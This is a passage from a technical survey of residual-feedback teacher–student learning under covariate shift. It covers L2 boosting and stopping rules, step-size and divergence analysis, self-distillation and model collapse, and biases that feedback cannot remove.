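Computing residuals requires source labels, and anyone who has those labels could train the student on them without a teacher. Yamamoto and Wainwright's experiments compare feedback with copying the teacher, but not with training on the source labels. The idealised student in their theory learns from target labels that do not exist in practice.

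In the theorem's setting, the teacher and student share a kernel, so a student fitted directly to the source labels is the same as a teacher with a freely chosen penalty. By the calculation above, this direct fit reaches the same rate as feedback, and by the theorem's lower bound, no method can do better by more than a constant factor. In the running example, direct kernel ridge regression with a penalty of 0.011 keeps 98.9% of A and 90.1% of B. With σ = 1 and 100 labels, its error is 0.028, the same as for feedback with γ = 0.001, and it needs only one fit.

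Direct fitting also has general guarantees under covariate shift. In *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) study kernel ridge regression on source labels alone, assuming that f₀ belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). They prove that if the target density is never more than B times the source density, this method achieves the best possible error rate, up to a logarithmic factor. Setting the penalty requires knowing B, but not the density ratio at each input. For kernel eigenvalues that fall like k^(−2), a shift with B = 8 halves the best penalty and raises the error bound fourfold.

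When the density ratio has no upper limit, Ma and colleagues weight each source example by the ratio, capped at a value that grows like √n. This again achieves the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors, as long as the ratio has a finite mean square over the source inputs. The simulation above with a source standard deviation of 0.9 has a shift of this kind, because the target distribution has heavier tails than the source. Unlike residual feedback, the weighted method requires the density ratio, which is hard to estimate with many input variables.

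The loop helps more when the student cannot express f₀. Direct fitting then finds the best student for the source inputs, while the loop is meant to find the best one for the target inputs. In the straight-line example, the line fitted directly to the source labels is x − 0.167 on average. It is 0.07 too high on the target, compared with 0.03 for the line learned with feedback. But copying the teacher does as well as feedback here, so the gain comes from using a teacher rather than from the feedback. Weighting the source examples by the density ratio would remove the bias, but it would ignore the 60% of labels outside the target range.

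A strict limit on the student can make it fail even when f₀ satisfies the limit. Ma and colleagues compared the usual penalty with a hard cap that limits the fitted function's norm to that of the true function. Without covariate shift, the two work equally well. Under a strong shift, with B of order n^(2/3), they construct a case in which the capped fit's error never goes to zero, while the penalised fit's error falls at least as fast as n^(−2/9), ignoring logarithms. The capped fit chooses the best function for the source inputs, which can be far from the best one for the target. In their simulations, the well-tuned penalised fit had a norm above the true one, and the excess grew with B. The loop projects the student at the target inputs, so it might avoid this failure, but neither paper tests that.

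The loop could also do better than direct fitting if the teacher's assumptions suit the data and the student's do not. Suppose boosted trees predict a table of medical measurements well, while a neural network trained on the same few labels overfits. In the loop, the network would learn only from corrections that the trees can express, evaluated at many unlabelled inputs. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the teacher and student share a kernel, which rules out any such advantage. The Laplace simulations use two different kernels, but the teacher's is deliberately the worse one, so the natural baseline is a direct fit with the student's kernel. That fit takes less computation than a single round of feedback, which requires fitting both the teacher and the student.

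## Setting the step size and deciding when to stop

Whether the feedback loop reaches its fixed point depends on the step size. If the student is flexible and has no penalty, the loop should stop before it reaches that point. Most of the theory on choosing the step size and when to stop comes from an older, simpler loop in which the same smoother is both teacher and student.

### Smoothing the residuals again

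In 1977 John Tukey proposed "twicing", which smooths the labels, then smooths the residuals and adds the result to the first fit. Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Boosting with the L2-Loss*, study what happens when this correction is repeated, a procedure called L2 boosting because it uses squared loss. Cornillon, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2008), in *Recursive Bias Estimation and L₂ Boosting*, derive the same procedure as a way to correct bias and call it iterative bias reduction. They start with a smoother that smooths far too much, use its smoothed residuals to estimate its bias, subtract that estimate, and repeat.

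Each round recovers a share t of whatever is still missing from a component, so a share 1 − t of the gap remains. After k rounds, counting the first fit, the fitted values are (I − (I − S)ᵏ)y, and the share recovered is

1 − (1 − t)ᵏ.

Residual feedback follows exactly this path if the source and target inputs coincide, the student can take any values without a penalty, and the step size is 1. In the running example, the loop has recovered 50%, 75% and 87.5% of component A after one, two and three rounds, compared with 9.1%, 17.4% and 24.9% of component B. It takes about 24 rounds to recover 90% of component B.

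The same formula shows how a kernel smoother's bias depends on its bandwidth h. A Gaussian smoother misses about ω²h²/2 of a slow wave sin(ωx), so after k rounds about (ω²h²/2)ᵏ of the wave is still missing. The bias is of order h² after one round, h⁴ after two and h⁶ after three. Park, Lee and Ha (2009) prove this in *L₂ boosting in kernel regression* for kernel smoothers with randomly placed inputs, provided that f₀ and the input density are smooth enough and x is not near an edge. The variance grows by at most a constant factor in each round.

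### Why the best stopping time differs between components

Suppose a component has true size v, and reproducing it in full would let through a noise variance of σ²/n. After k rounds its expected squared error is

(1 − t)²ᵏv² + (1 − (1 − t)ᵏ)²σ²/n.

The first term is the squared bias, which falls in every round, and the second is the variance, which rises. The sum is smallest when the missing share equals (σ²/n)/(v² + σ²/n), which happens at

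k = log(1 + nv²/σ²) / (−log(1 − t)).

With v = 1 and σ²/n = 0.1, this gives about 3.5 rounds for A and 25 for B.

| Rounds | A recovered | Error in A | B recovered | Error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.275 | 9.1% | 0.827 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.119 | 17.4% | 0.686 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 0.092 | 31.7% | 0.477 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.100 | 61.4% | 0.186 |
| 25 | 100% | 0.100 | 90.8% | 0.091 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.100 | 100% | 0.100 |

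Both components must share one stopping time. Here 25 rounds is the better compromise, since the extra rounds raise A's error by less than 0.01 and lower B's by nearly 0.4. The balance changes if fine detail is mostly noise. If B's true size were 0.1 instead of 1, its error would be lowest after one round, at 0.009, and would rise to 0.082 by round 25.

The variance also rises more and more slowly. Each new parameter in a linear regression adds σ²/n to the average variance, whereas the amount added by each round of boosting eventually shrinks exponentially. Bühlmann and Yu show that the average error at the inputs approaches σ², the error of a model that reproduces every label. They regard this as part of the reason boosting resists overfitting. They also show that boosting is sure to improve on a single fit if nv²/σ² exceeds 1/(1 − t)² − 1 in every component with t < 1. The threshold is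 3 for A and 0.21 for B, so a weak teacher benefits at lower signal levels than a strong one.

If the source and target inputs share eigenvectors, covariate shift does not change the best stopping time for each component, because it rescales signal and noise by the same factor. It does change how much each component counts toward the total error, so if the target inputs give more weight to fine patterns than the source inputs do, the loop should run longer than would be best for the source data.

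### Choosing the number of rounds from data

Cornillon and colleagues illustrate the problem with 50 noisy observations of sin(5πx) and a Gaussian smoother with bandwidth 0.2. The first fit is nearly flat. After 500 rounds the curve is very close to the true function, but by 100,000 rounds it is clearly worse. The bandwidth formula from the section on teacher capacity explains the initial improvement. A single fit keeps 0.7% of the wave, so the loop should have recovered about 7% of it after 10 rounds, 51% after 100 and 97% after 500.

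The training residuals can't reveal when to stop, since they keep shrinking as the curve approaches the labels. Generalised cross-validation (GCV) corrects for this by choosing the k that minimises

(mean squared residual) / (1 − d/n)²,

where d is the effective degrees of freedom, the sum of the shares 1 − (1 − t)ᵏ over all components. For example, suppose that with 50 labels the mean squared residual is 0.30 after 50 rounds, with d = 5, and 0.25 after 200 rounds, with d = 10. The criterion is then 0.37 after 50 rounds and 0.39 after 200, so the earlier stop is better even though its residuals are larger.

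In simulations with 50 labels, Cornillon and colleagues compared GCV with other rules:

- The Akaike information criterion (AIC) often stopped too late, sometimes at the last round allowed.
- A corrected version of AIC with a heavier penalty usually stopped too early.
- Leave-one-out cross-validation tended to stop slightly late but worked well.
- Five-fold cross-validation and a single held-out set gave very variable answers.

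GCV came closest to the best round. With 100 or more labels, most of the rules agreed. Stopping late added less error than stopping early, because the error fell steeply to its minimum and then stayed nearly flat, as it does for the two components in the table.

The next table gives their median results for sin(5πx) with 50 labels and normally distributed noise. GCV chose the number of rounds in each case. The last row is a single fit with a tuned penalty or bandwidth.

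| Starting smoother | Spline: rounds | Spline: error | Gaussian kernel: rounds | Gaussian kernel: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very smooth | 4,077 | 0.0273 | 385 | 0.0231 |
| Medium | 65 | 0.0282 | 27 | 0.0254 |
| Least smooth | 2 | 0.0293 | 4 | 0.0368 |
| Tuned, one fit only | 1 | 0.0379 | 1 | 0.0486 |

The very smooth start did best here, probably because many rounds of a weak smoother separate slow waves from fast ones more sharply than a few rounds of a stronger one. Boosting did not always beat a tuned single fit. On a fourth-degree polynomial, two of the three boosted splines had slightly higher errors than the tuned spline.

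The method also works with more input variables. Cornillon and colleagues predicted house prices in 506 districts of Boston from 13 input variables, using 1,230 rounds of a very smooth Gaussian kernel smoother. The mean squared error on held-out districts was 7.35, compared with 9.59 for the best competing method, a form of boosting that fits one variable at a time.

Cornillon, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011), in *Iterative Bias Reduction Multivariate Smoothing in R*, report that the GCV curve can have several local minima and that most criteria of this kind break down when the smoother nearly reproduces the labels. Their software therefore caps the degrees of freedom at two thirds of n by default and searches separate ranges of k for the minimum. A single eigenvalue decomposition gives the fit for every k, so the software doesn't have to run the rounds one by one.

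GCV needs the matrix S, which a tree ensemble or a neural network does not have. For those teachers, the practical choice is to hold out some labels and keep the student from the round with the lowest held-out error. Park and colleagues describe a version for kernel smoothers that also tunes the bandwidth. It finds the bandwidth with the lowest error on a separate sample for each number of rounds, then keeps the best combination of rounds and bandwidth. Under covariate shift, the held-out errors have to be weighted towards the target inputs, as they are when measuring the teacher's bias.

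### What the right number of rounds can achieve

With the right stopping time, a teacher with a fixed penalty can reach the best possible error rate. Bühlmann and Yu prove this for smoothing splines in one variable. Suppose the spline penalises the r-th derivative and the true function has p derivatives, with p at least r. The factors t fall like j^(−2r) from one component to the next, so k rounds recover about the first k^(1/(2r)) components. The best number to recover is of order n^(1/(2p+1)), which requires

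k of order n^(2r/(2p+1)),

and the squared error then falls like n^(−2p/(2p+1)). For the usual cubic spline (r = 2) and a function with two derivatives, 32 times as many labels call for 16 times as many rounds. If the function has four derivatives, the same increase calls for fewer than five times as many rounds, and the error falls faster.

Cornillon and colleagues extend the result to thin-plate splines, which generalize smoothing splines to several input variables. With d variables, a fixed penalty and fairly evenly spread inputs, some number of rounds achieves the best rate, n^(−2p/(2p+d)). They also prove that GCV can choose the number of rounds when p is unknown. As n grows, the ratio of the error at the chosen round to the error at the best round in the search range approaches 1.

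Park and colleagues instead fix the number of rounds and shrink the bandwidth as the sample grows. If the function has four derivatives, twicing with a well-chosen bandwidth is enough to achieve the best convergence rate.

These results resemble the theorem in the previous section, with early stopping in place of the student's penalty γ. Someone using residual feedback can therefore either tune the penalty and run until the student stops changing, or use almost no penalty and tune the number of rounds. Tuning both at once is harder because the best value of each depends on the other.

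### Step size

With step size η, each round recovers a share ηt of the remaining gap, so the share recovered after k rounds is 1 − (1 − ηt)ᵏ. When ηt is small, this is close to 1 − e^(−ηkt), which depends on η and k only through their product. Component B reaches 90% after about 24 rounds at η = 1 and about 252 at η = 0.1. The smaller step produces nearly the same sequence of students in finer increments, which allows a more precise choice of stopping time.

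The step can also be too large. If ηt is between 1 and 2, the component overshoots and then oscillates with shrinking errors, and if ηt is above 2, the oscillations grow. Kernel ridge regression and smoothing splines never have t above 1, so any η below 2 is safe. In the running example the largest t is 0.5, and η = 2 is a good choice because it recovers all of A in one round and 90% of B in about 12. Real data usually contain some component with t close to 1, which rules out steps much above 1.

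Small steps are better justified when refitting the teacher adds fresh randomness, as it does for a neural network with random starting weights, because they average over many refits. Suppose each refit adds an independent error of variance e² to the estimate for component A. The student then ends up fluctuating with variance 1.33e² at η = 1 and 0.10e² at η = 0.1. Small steps don't reduce the noise in the labels, which is the same in every round. *Boosting Algorithms* (2008) uses a step of 0.1 in one of its spline examples, and Yamamoto and Wainwright use 0.1 and 0.2 in their convergence tests with neural networks.

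### Loops that diverge

So far t has been between 0 and 1, but some common smoothers have components with negative t. Take three points in a row and a smoother that replaces each value by the average of itself and its immediate neighbours. If the student's errors are 3, −4 and 3, the smoother returns

(3 − 4)/2 = −0.5, (3 − 4 + 3)/3 ≈ 0.67 and (−4 + 3)/2 = −0.5.

Every estimate has the wrong sign, so subtracting them makes each error one sixth larger, giving 3.5, −4.67 and 3.5. Here t = −1/6, and the error grows by the same factor in every round.

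If the teacher returns a negative multiple t of a wave, the error in that wave grows like (1 + η|t|)ᵏ over k rounds. For example, a window average of width 0.6 covers one and a half periods of sin(5πx), so a window centred on a crest contains one crest and two troughs. Away from the edges, the average therefore returns about −21% of the wave, so t ≈ −0.21. At η = 1, the error in that wave is about 7 times its original size after 10 rounds and more than 120 times after 25.

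Cornillon and colleagues show that a uniform window, which weights all labels inside it equally, has a negative component whenever two inputs fall in a third input's window but not in each other's. Nearly every data set contains three such inputs. A similar condition applies to the Epanechnikov kernel, whose weights fall to zero along a parabola. The Gaussian and triangular kernels avoid negative components because their Fourier transforms are never negative, so they cannot invert a wave. In a test with two input variables and 100 points, the Epanechnikov smoother had begun to show the true surface after 5 rounds but was noisy and unstable after 25. The Gaussian smoother fit well after 50 rounds and then deteriorated slowly.

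Nearest-neighbour averages have the same problem. For evenly spaced inputs and any number of neighbours between 1 and n, the 2008 paper proves that a round can enlarge some pattern of residuals. This result is slightly weaker than proving that the pattern keeps growing, but with ten neighbours the fitted curve exploded within five rounds.

Reducing the step size only slows the growth, because 1 + η|t| is above 1 for every positive η. Cornillon and colleagues remedy this by replacing S with SSᵀ, the smoother multiplied by its transpose. If S is symmetric, this turns t into t², which cannot be negative. For a kernel smoother, fitting the teacher to the residuals and then again to its own predictions has the same effect. Squaring also shrinks the useful factors, which slows learning. With t² in place of t, component B would need about 277 rounds to reach 90%. In Cornillon and colleagues' experiments,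 the modified smoother did worse than the original wherever the original was stable.

One can check for divergence before using any labels by replacing the residuals with random numbers, then repeatedly fitting the teacher to the current residuals and subtracting its fit. If the residuals eventually grow, the loop will diverge on real data too.

### Whether a student penalty prevents divergence

A penalty pulls the student back towards zero in every round, so it might be expected to stop the growth. For a kernel ridge student that shares eigenvectors with the teacher, write g = γ/s̃ for the strength of the penalty on one component. One round changes the student's size c in that component to

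(c − ηt(c − v)) / (1 + ηg).

Suppose t = −0.2. The distance from the fixed point is then multiplied by (1 + 0.2η)/(1 + ηg) in each round. If g is below 0.2, the loop diverges at every step size. If g is above 0.2, it converges at every step size, but to

c = −0.2v / (g − 0.2),

which has the wrong sign. The table gives the result for v = 1, alongside a student that copies the same teacher with the same penalty.

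| Penalty strength g | Feedback settles at | Copying gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Diverges | −0.18 |
| 0.25 | −4.00 | −0.16 |
| 0.4 | −1.00 | −0.14 |
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| 10 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The penalty therefore makes the loop settle on a wrong answer. In this component, feedback does worse than copying at every penalty strength, and both do worse than leaving the component at zero. A penalty barely strong enough to stop the divergence is especially dangerous, because the loop appears to have converged while the student's value is several times too large and has the wrong sign.

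This does little harm if the affected components are fine ripples that the true function hardly contains. Such ripples usually have a small s̃, so a modest γ suppresses them. For example, s̃ = 0.01 and γ = 0.01 give g = 1, and the student in the previous section kept 98% of component A with the same γ. If the ripples are an important part of the true function, a different teacher is needed.

The closed-form solution can hide the loop's divergence. With no penalty and no noise, c = v is a fixed point even when t is negative, so solving the linear system gives the right answer even though the loop would diverge from it. With noise, the solution also contains the noise that passed through the teacher's small factor, scaled back up to full size.

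### A convergence guarantee for other teachers

Trees and neural networks have no fixed factors t. In their Theorem 3, Yamamoto and Wainwright replace these factors with two conditions on how the teacher's error estimate ĝ changes as the student moves away from a fixed point f̂. Here Δf is the student's distance from f̂ at the target inputs, and Δĝ is the resulting change in the estimate. Averages are over those inputs, as before.

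- **Approximate co-coercivity:** ⟨Δf, Δĝ⟩ ≥ (‖Δĝ‖² − ε²)/β. The estimate has to change in broadly the same direction as the student, and by no more than about β times as much.
- **Approximate monotonicity:** ⟨Δf, Δĝ⟩ ≥ μ(‖Δf‖² − ε²). The estimate has to respond to every possible error at a rate of at least μ.

The tolerance ε allows for irregular behaviour, such as a tree choosing different splits after a tiny change in the residuals. For a symmetric linear smoother without covariate shift, ε can be zero, β is the largest t and μ is the smallest t. A smoother with a negative t fails both conditions unless ε is large enough to cover the errors it reverses.

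The theorem measures progress by the defect, which is the change that one further round would make to the student. If only the first condition holds and η = 1/β, the smallest squared defect up to round K is at most

2‖f⁰ − f̂‖²/(K + 1) + 4ε²/β².

If both conditions hold and η = μ/β², the squared defect after K rounds is at most a constant times

(1 − μ²/β²)ᴷ‖f⁰ − f̂‖² + 4ε².

The first guarantee is slow, since reducing the leading term a hundredfold takes about a hundred times as many rounds. The second is geometric, so the leading term shrinks by the same factor every round. In both, the defect may level off at a value set by ε. The proof assumes convexity, as the earlier bounds do, and neural network students generally lack it.

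In the running example, β = 0.5 and μ = 0.091, so the recommended step size for the geometric guarantee is η = 0.36. At that step size, component B takes about 68 rounds to reach 90%, compared with 24 at η = 1. The recommended step is small because the guarantee must also hold for teachers much less regular than a linear smoother. A kernel teacher with many components has some values of t very close to zero, which makes μ tiny, so only the slow guarantee is useful in practice.

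Yamamoto and Wainwright also plot the defect for a student that sorts images into ten classes with a logistic model. The teachers are neural networks with two hidden layers of 4 to 16 units each. The plots average 100 random trials at each of the two step sizes and illustrate the convergence the theorem describes. Yamamoto and Wainwright do not verify the two conditions for these networks, but they argue that the conditions should hold when the teacher approximates the true error well. They leave a detailed study to future work.

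A small defect is weak evidence that the student is good. With η = 1 and t = 0.001, a student that has learned nothing in a component has a defect of only 0.1% of the signal there, so the loop looks finished before the first update. The defect should therefore be read together with the error on held-out labels.

### Signs that a loop is going wrong

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
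| The change per round grows, and a smaller step only slows the growth | Components with negative t | Switch to a Gaussian kernel, or fit the teacher twice per round |
| The student swings back and forth with growing changes | Step too large | Halve the step |
| The change per round levels off well above zero | Random refits or jumps in the teacher | Take smaller steps, or average several refits |
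| Training residuals shrink while held-out error rises | The student is fitting noise | Return to the best earlier round, or increase the penalty |
| The loop converges, but held-out error is higher than for copying | Penalty too heavy or too light, or negative t behind a penalty | Retune the penalty, then run the random-number test |
| The stopping rule picks the last round allowed | Search range too short, or a criterion that fails near interpolation | Plot the whole curve and cap the degrees of freedom |
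| The stopping rule picks the first or second round | The teacher had little bias to correct | Use the teacher's first fit, or start from a smoother teacher |
| Changes are tiny from the start, but held-out residuals show a clear pattern | The teacher barely responds to that pattern, or not at all | Test the teacher on the pattern directly, and replace it if it returns nothing |

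## Recognising bias that feedback cannot remove

Some errors remain no matter how long the loop runs or how carefully its step size is chosen. This can happen when the teacher returns nothing for a pattern, when no real labels enter the loop, or when the labels come from the wrong inputs or are systematically wrong. Unlike the divergence that negative factors cause, these failures don't show in the loop's behaviour, because the student can converge just as it would in a successful run.

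### Teachers that are blind to a pattern

A teacher is blind to a component if its shrinkage factor t is zero. When only that component remains in the residuals, the teacher predicts zero. The commonest blind teachers are projections, smoothers that leave their own output unchanged when one applies them again. Cornillon and colleagues list linear regression, bin smoothers (which average the labels within fixed intervals) and regression splines (polynomial pieces with fixed joints), and their 2011 paper adds polynomial regression. For a projection S² = S, so smoothing the residuals gives

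S(y − Sy) = Sy − S²y = 0.

Suppose the true function is x², the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the teacher is a least-squares straight line. A flexible student starts at zero and has no penalty. With η = 1, the first round gives the student the line x − 0.167 on average, which is 0.167 too low at both ends and 0.083 too high in the middle. The remaining errors average zero and have no overall slope, so the teacher fits a flat line at zero to them. The loop has converged after one update, and more labels would not remove this bias.

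The formula for the remaining bias gives the same result. A kernel ridge student misses a share γ/(a + γ) of each component, where a = s̃t. The curved part of x² has t = 0, so a = 0 and the student misses all of it for every positive γ. At γ = 0 the formula becomes 0/0, because a component of any size is then a fixed point and the student keeps whatever curvature it started with. A neural network student could therefore retain arbitrary curvature from its random starting weights.

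Trees avoid this problem because they are fitted with new splits for each set of residuals. The best stump (a tree with a single split) for x² splits at about x = 0.64. The residuals still rise on both sides of the split, so the next stump splits elsewhere. Each fit is a projection once the split is fixed, but the projection changes each round, so the loop keeps reducing the residuals.

Stumps still cannot capture interactions between variables. Each stump uses one variable, so a sum of stumps is always a sum of one-variable functions, as *Boosting Algorithms* explains. Suppose two inputs are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and the true function is their product. Whichever input a stump splits on, the average label is zero on both sides, so the teacher cannot improve the fit even in the first round. Larger trees can represent the product, but a fitting program that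 requires every split to improve the fit immediately would still stop before making any split.

Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023) study a related loop in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*. Their method groups the inputs that currently receive the same prediction and fits a new model from a given class within each group. It reaches the best possible predictor if, on every subset of inputs where the true function varies, some model in the class has a lower squared error than the best constant. They also prove that this condition is necessary, in the sense that without it a predictor can fall short of the best possible even when no model in the class can detect its errors within any group.

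Grouping inputs by their predictions and fitting a new line within each group can correct a linear teacher's bias. If the target is x² and the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the first line sorts the inputs into groups, and the new lines follow the curve when the groups are narrow. But if the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best line through x² is flat at one third. Every input then has the same prediction, so there is only one group, and the next line is the same as the first.

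One can test for blindness by fitting a different kind of model to the residuals. Shah and Bühlmann (2015), in *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models*, made this a formal test. They apply a second regression method to the residuals of a linear model, measure how well it predicts them, and use simulation to find how well it could predict them by chance. *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models* (2019) trains the second method on separate data, so it can be as flexible as a random forest or boosted trees.

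For a feedback loop, a simple version of this test needs two sets of held-out labels. It fits the second model to the student's residuals on the first set, then correlates that model's predictions with the residuals on the second. In the straight-line example, the missing curve has a root-mean-square size of 0.075. If the label noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the curve accounts for about 6% of the variance of the residuals, so even a perfect model of the curve would correlate with them at only 0.24. Chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.1 with 100 examples and 0.05 with 400, so the second set should contain several hundred labels.

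Testing the teacher directly on any pattern the second model finds shows whether the teacher cannot detect the pattern or only shrinks it. If the second model finds nothing, the student may be sound, or the second model may be unable to detect the pattern the student misses.

### Loops without real labels

Suppose someone has the teacher's outputs but no labels. If two possible true functions f₀ and f₁ satisfy Tf₀ = Tf₁, then for any noise w

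T(f₀ + w) = T(f₁ + w).

The outputs are identical in the two cases, so any method that uses only the outputs gives the same answer in both and is wrong in at least one. For example, with many evenly spread inputs, the straight-line teacher produces the same outputs for x² as for x − 0.167, so no student can learn from them whether the truth is curved.

Partial shrinkage is different if one can rerun the teacher's fitting procedure. Suppose the teacher's output for component A is 0.5. The truth could be 1 with a teacher that halves it, or 0.5 with an unbiased teacher. Refitting the teacher to its own output settles the matter: if the second fit gives 0.25, the teacher halves this component and the true size is 1, apart from noise. More generally, a linear teacher's estimate of the student's error is

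T(f̂ − y) = Tf̂ − Ty.

Anyone who has stored Ty and can refit the teacher at the source inputs can therefore run the whole loop without the labels. The same fact appears in the algebra of Cornillon and colleagues, who estimate the smoother's bias as (S − I) times its first fit. The information still comes from real labels, through Ty. The method fails where t = 0. It also fails for trees and neural networks, because fitting them to a difference does not give the difference of two fits.

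A loop has no such anchor if each round replaces the labels with the latest model's predictions. This is called self-distillation when teacher and student have the same form. With a fixed penalty, each round multiplies every component by t again. For the running example with λ = 1, the table compares this loop with two that use real labels in every round. The feedback student has no penalty and a step size of 1.

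| Fit | Self-distillation: A | Self-distillation: B | Equal mix with labels: A | Equal mix with labels: B | Residual feedback: A | Residual feedback: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.1% | 50% | 9.1% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% | 37.5% | 5.0% | 75% | 17.4% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.08% | 34.4% | 4.8% | 87.5% | 24.9% |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 33.3% | 4.8% | 100% | 100% |

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, proved that repeated self-distillation suppresses weak components faster than strong ones. They fix the permitted training error rather than the penalty, so the penalty changes from round to round. Once the targets are small enough that the zero function meets the permitted error, the student becomes exactly zero. They also self-distilled image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for more than ten rounds. Test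 accuracy rose at first, as the extra smoothing reduced overfitting, and then declined.

Mixing in real labels prevents the collapse but doesn't remove the bias. Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance*, give weight α to the true labels and 1 − α to the previous model's predictions. With a fixed α above zero, the student approaches an ordinary kernel ridge fit with a penalty of λ/α. An equal mix doubles the penalty, so component A settles at 1/(1 + 2), or one third, compared with one half after a single fit to the labels.

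The same ingredients can correct the bias if the teacher's predictions get a negative weight. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, use the opposite convention, with weight ξ on the teacher and 1 − ξ on the labels, and let ξ take any value. They show that the best ξ is negative when the teacher's penalty is too heavy. At ξ = −1, the student's target is

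2y − ŷ = y + (y − ŷ),

where ŷ is the teacher's prediction. The student is thus trained on the label plus the amount by which the teacher missed it. With the same penalty as the teacher, it keeps 75% of A, the same as two rounds of residual feedback. Dang and colleagues prove that the student with the best ξ beats its teacher at every penalty where a slight change in the penalty would alter the teacher's error. In a simulation they compared this single round with 20 rounds that used the best fixed weight between 0 and 1. Allowing negative weights mattered most when the teacher's penalty was too heavy.

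Training on a model's own predictions can still reduce variance. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) study linear regression with more coefficients than examples. After an initial fit to noisy labels, each round draws fresh inputs, labels them with the previous model and fits a new model to them. The new inputs cannot determine every coefficient, so each round loses some noise and some signal. The signal survives longer in directions where the inputs vary strongly.

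Their formulas show how large the effect can be. Suppose there are twice as many coefficients as examples, the signal and noise each have variance 1, and the inputs have 25 times as much variance in the signal's direction as in any other. The squared error falls from 1.00 after the initial fit to 0.075 after six rounds of self-training. It then rises to 0.13 after ten rounds and 0.75 after fifty, approaching the error of a model that always predicts zero, which is 1. The squared bias increases throughout, so the early improvement comes entirely from lower variance. Wu, Yang and Sun propose a version of generalised cross-validation to choose when to stop.

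Recursive training can also remove a relevant variable from the model entirely, instead of only shrinking its effect. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines pipelines that first rank the input variables by their relation to the labels and keep only the top ones. When each generation of the model labels data for the next, the ranking drifts, and relevant variables can fall below the cut-off. No later model restricted to the selected variables can recover what the missing ones contributed. Zhang and Chen tested this on a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene-expression variables. Recursive labels shifted the selection away from the variables chosen with real labels, and the error rose even when the final model was fitted to real labels.

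Keeping a fixed fraction of real labels preserves part of the original ranking of the variables but does not make it more precise over time. Accumulating data from all generations can avoid the problem, but only if the pooled labels still rank the relevant variables above the others and the sample grows large enough to reveal this ranking. If the pooled labels reverse the ranking, more data cannot correct it.

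Other proposals bring in outside information each round. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) mixes fresh real labels with synthetic ones and derives the best weight for the real labels. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) filters synthetic examples with a verifier, and finds that the benefit depends on the verifier's bias and on how selective it is. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) also studies whether verification can make self-generated data useful without more real labels. A verifier can supply information that the model lacks, but its bias affects which examples it keeps.

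*Escaping Collapse* (2025) describes a similar scheme for language models. In each round, a weak labeller receives the prompts that the model still answers wrongly and answers at least a share β of them correctly. The set of unsolved prompts shrinks by at least that share each round, so with β = 0.1, at most a tenth of the prompts remain after 22 rounds. This guarantee requires the labeller to answer some of the remaining prompts correctly in every round. If it always fails on one kind of prompt, it cannot correct the model's errors there, just as a stump cannot detect an interaction.

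One can check whether a loop uses real labels by changing the labels in one region, rerunning a round from the same student and random seed, and seeing whether the update changes. If it doesn't, the round isn't using the labels from that region. A steady fall in the spread of the student's predictions is another warning sign, because residual feedback normally increases the spread when the student starts at zero.

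### Labels from the wrong place

Real labels cannot correct the student where they provide no information. Suppose the source inputs lie between 0 and 1 but the target inputs extend to 2. Two possible true functions that agree up to 1 and differ beyond it give the same source labels, so no method can distinguish them from those labels. A teacher with a short-range Gaussian kernel returns almost zero far beyond x = 1, whatever the residuals are. A flexible student's predictions there therefore drift to zero if the student has a penalty, and keep their starting values if it does not. A straight-line teacher does extrapolate, but if the truth is x², it predicts 1.83 at x = 2 instead of 4.

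More source labels still reduce the error, though slowly, under the harmful covariate shift that Yamamoto and Wainwright analyse. But more labels from the same source inputs do not change the error where those inputs lack coverage.

Weather forecasting has a similar problem. Forecasters regularly adjust a model's forecast towards new observations. The average adjustment estimates the model's bias, and they can subtract this estimate before running the model again. *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction* (Bach, 2026) proves that, for a linear model with a constant bias and unbiased observations, repeating this correction removes all the bias that the observations can reveal. The remaining bias is equivalent to a constant offset in unobserved directions, which no method can detect from the observations alone.

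The correction does reach some unobserved variables, because the forecasting system estimates how errors in different variables are related. Similarly, a teacher can improve the student's predictions at inputs far from any label if the teacher's assumptions about similarity are correct, but we cannot use the source labels to check those assumptions.

Counting the source inputs within about a bandwidth of each target input can reveal gaps in coverage. With many input variables, it may be easier to train a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. Where the classifier gives an input a probability near one of belonging to the target, there are probably too few source labels nearby. One can also compare two different teachers that predict held-out source labels equally well. If their predictions differ at a target input, the prediction there depends on their assumptions. Agreement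 is weaker evidence, since both teachers may make the same mistake.

The labels can also come from a place where inputs and labels are related differently, so the problem is no longer covariate shift alone. In the two-hospital example, this happens if the second hospital's scanner makes the same tissue look brighter. Suppose the average label for a given input is 0.2 lower at the second hospital. A successful loop learns the first hospital's relation, so its predictions are 0.2 too high at the second. Held-out labels from the first hospital do not reveal this error.

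A small random sample of target labels can reveal the difference. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, 36 labels give a standard error of 0.05, which is enough to detect an average error of 0.2. If the errors occur only where source inputs are sparse, the likely cause is poor coverage. If they also occur where source inputs are plentiful, and the student predicts held-out source labels well there, the relation between inputs and labels probably differs between source and target. If it differs by a constant, a one-pass correction with the target labels may be enough.

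### Labels with a systematic error

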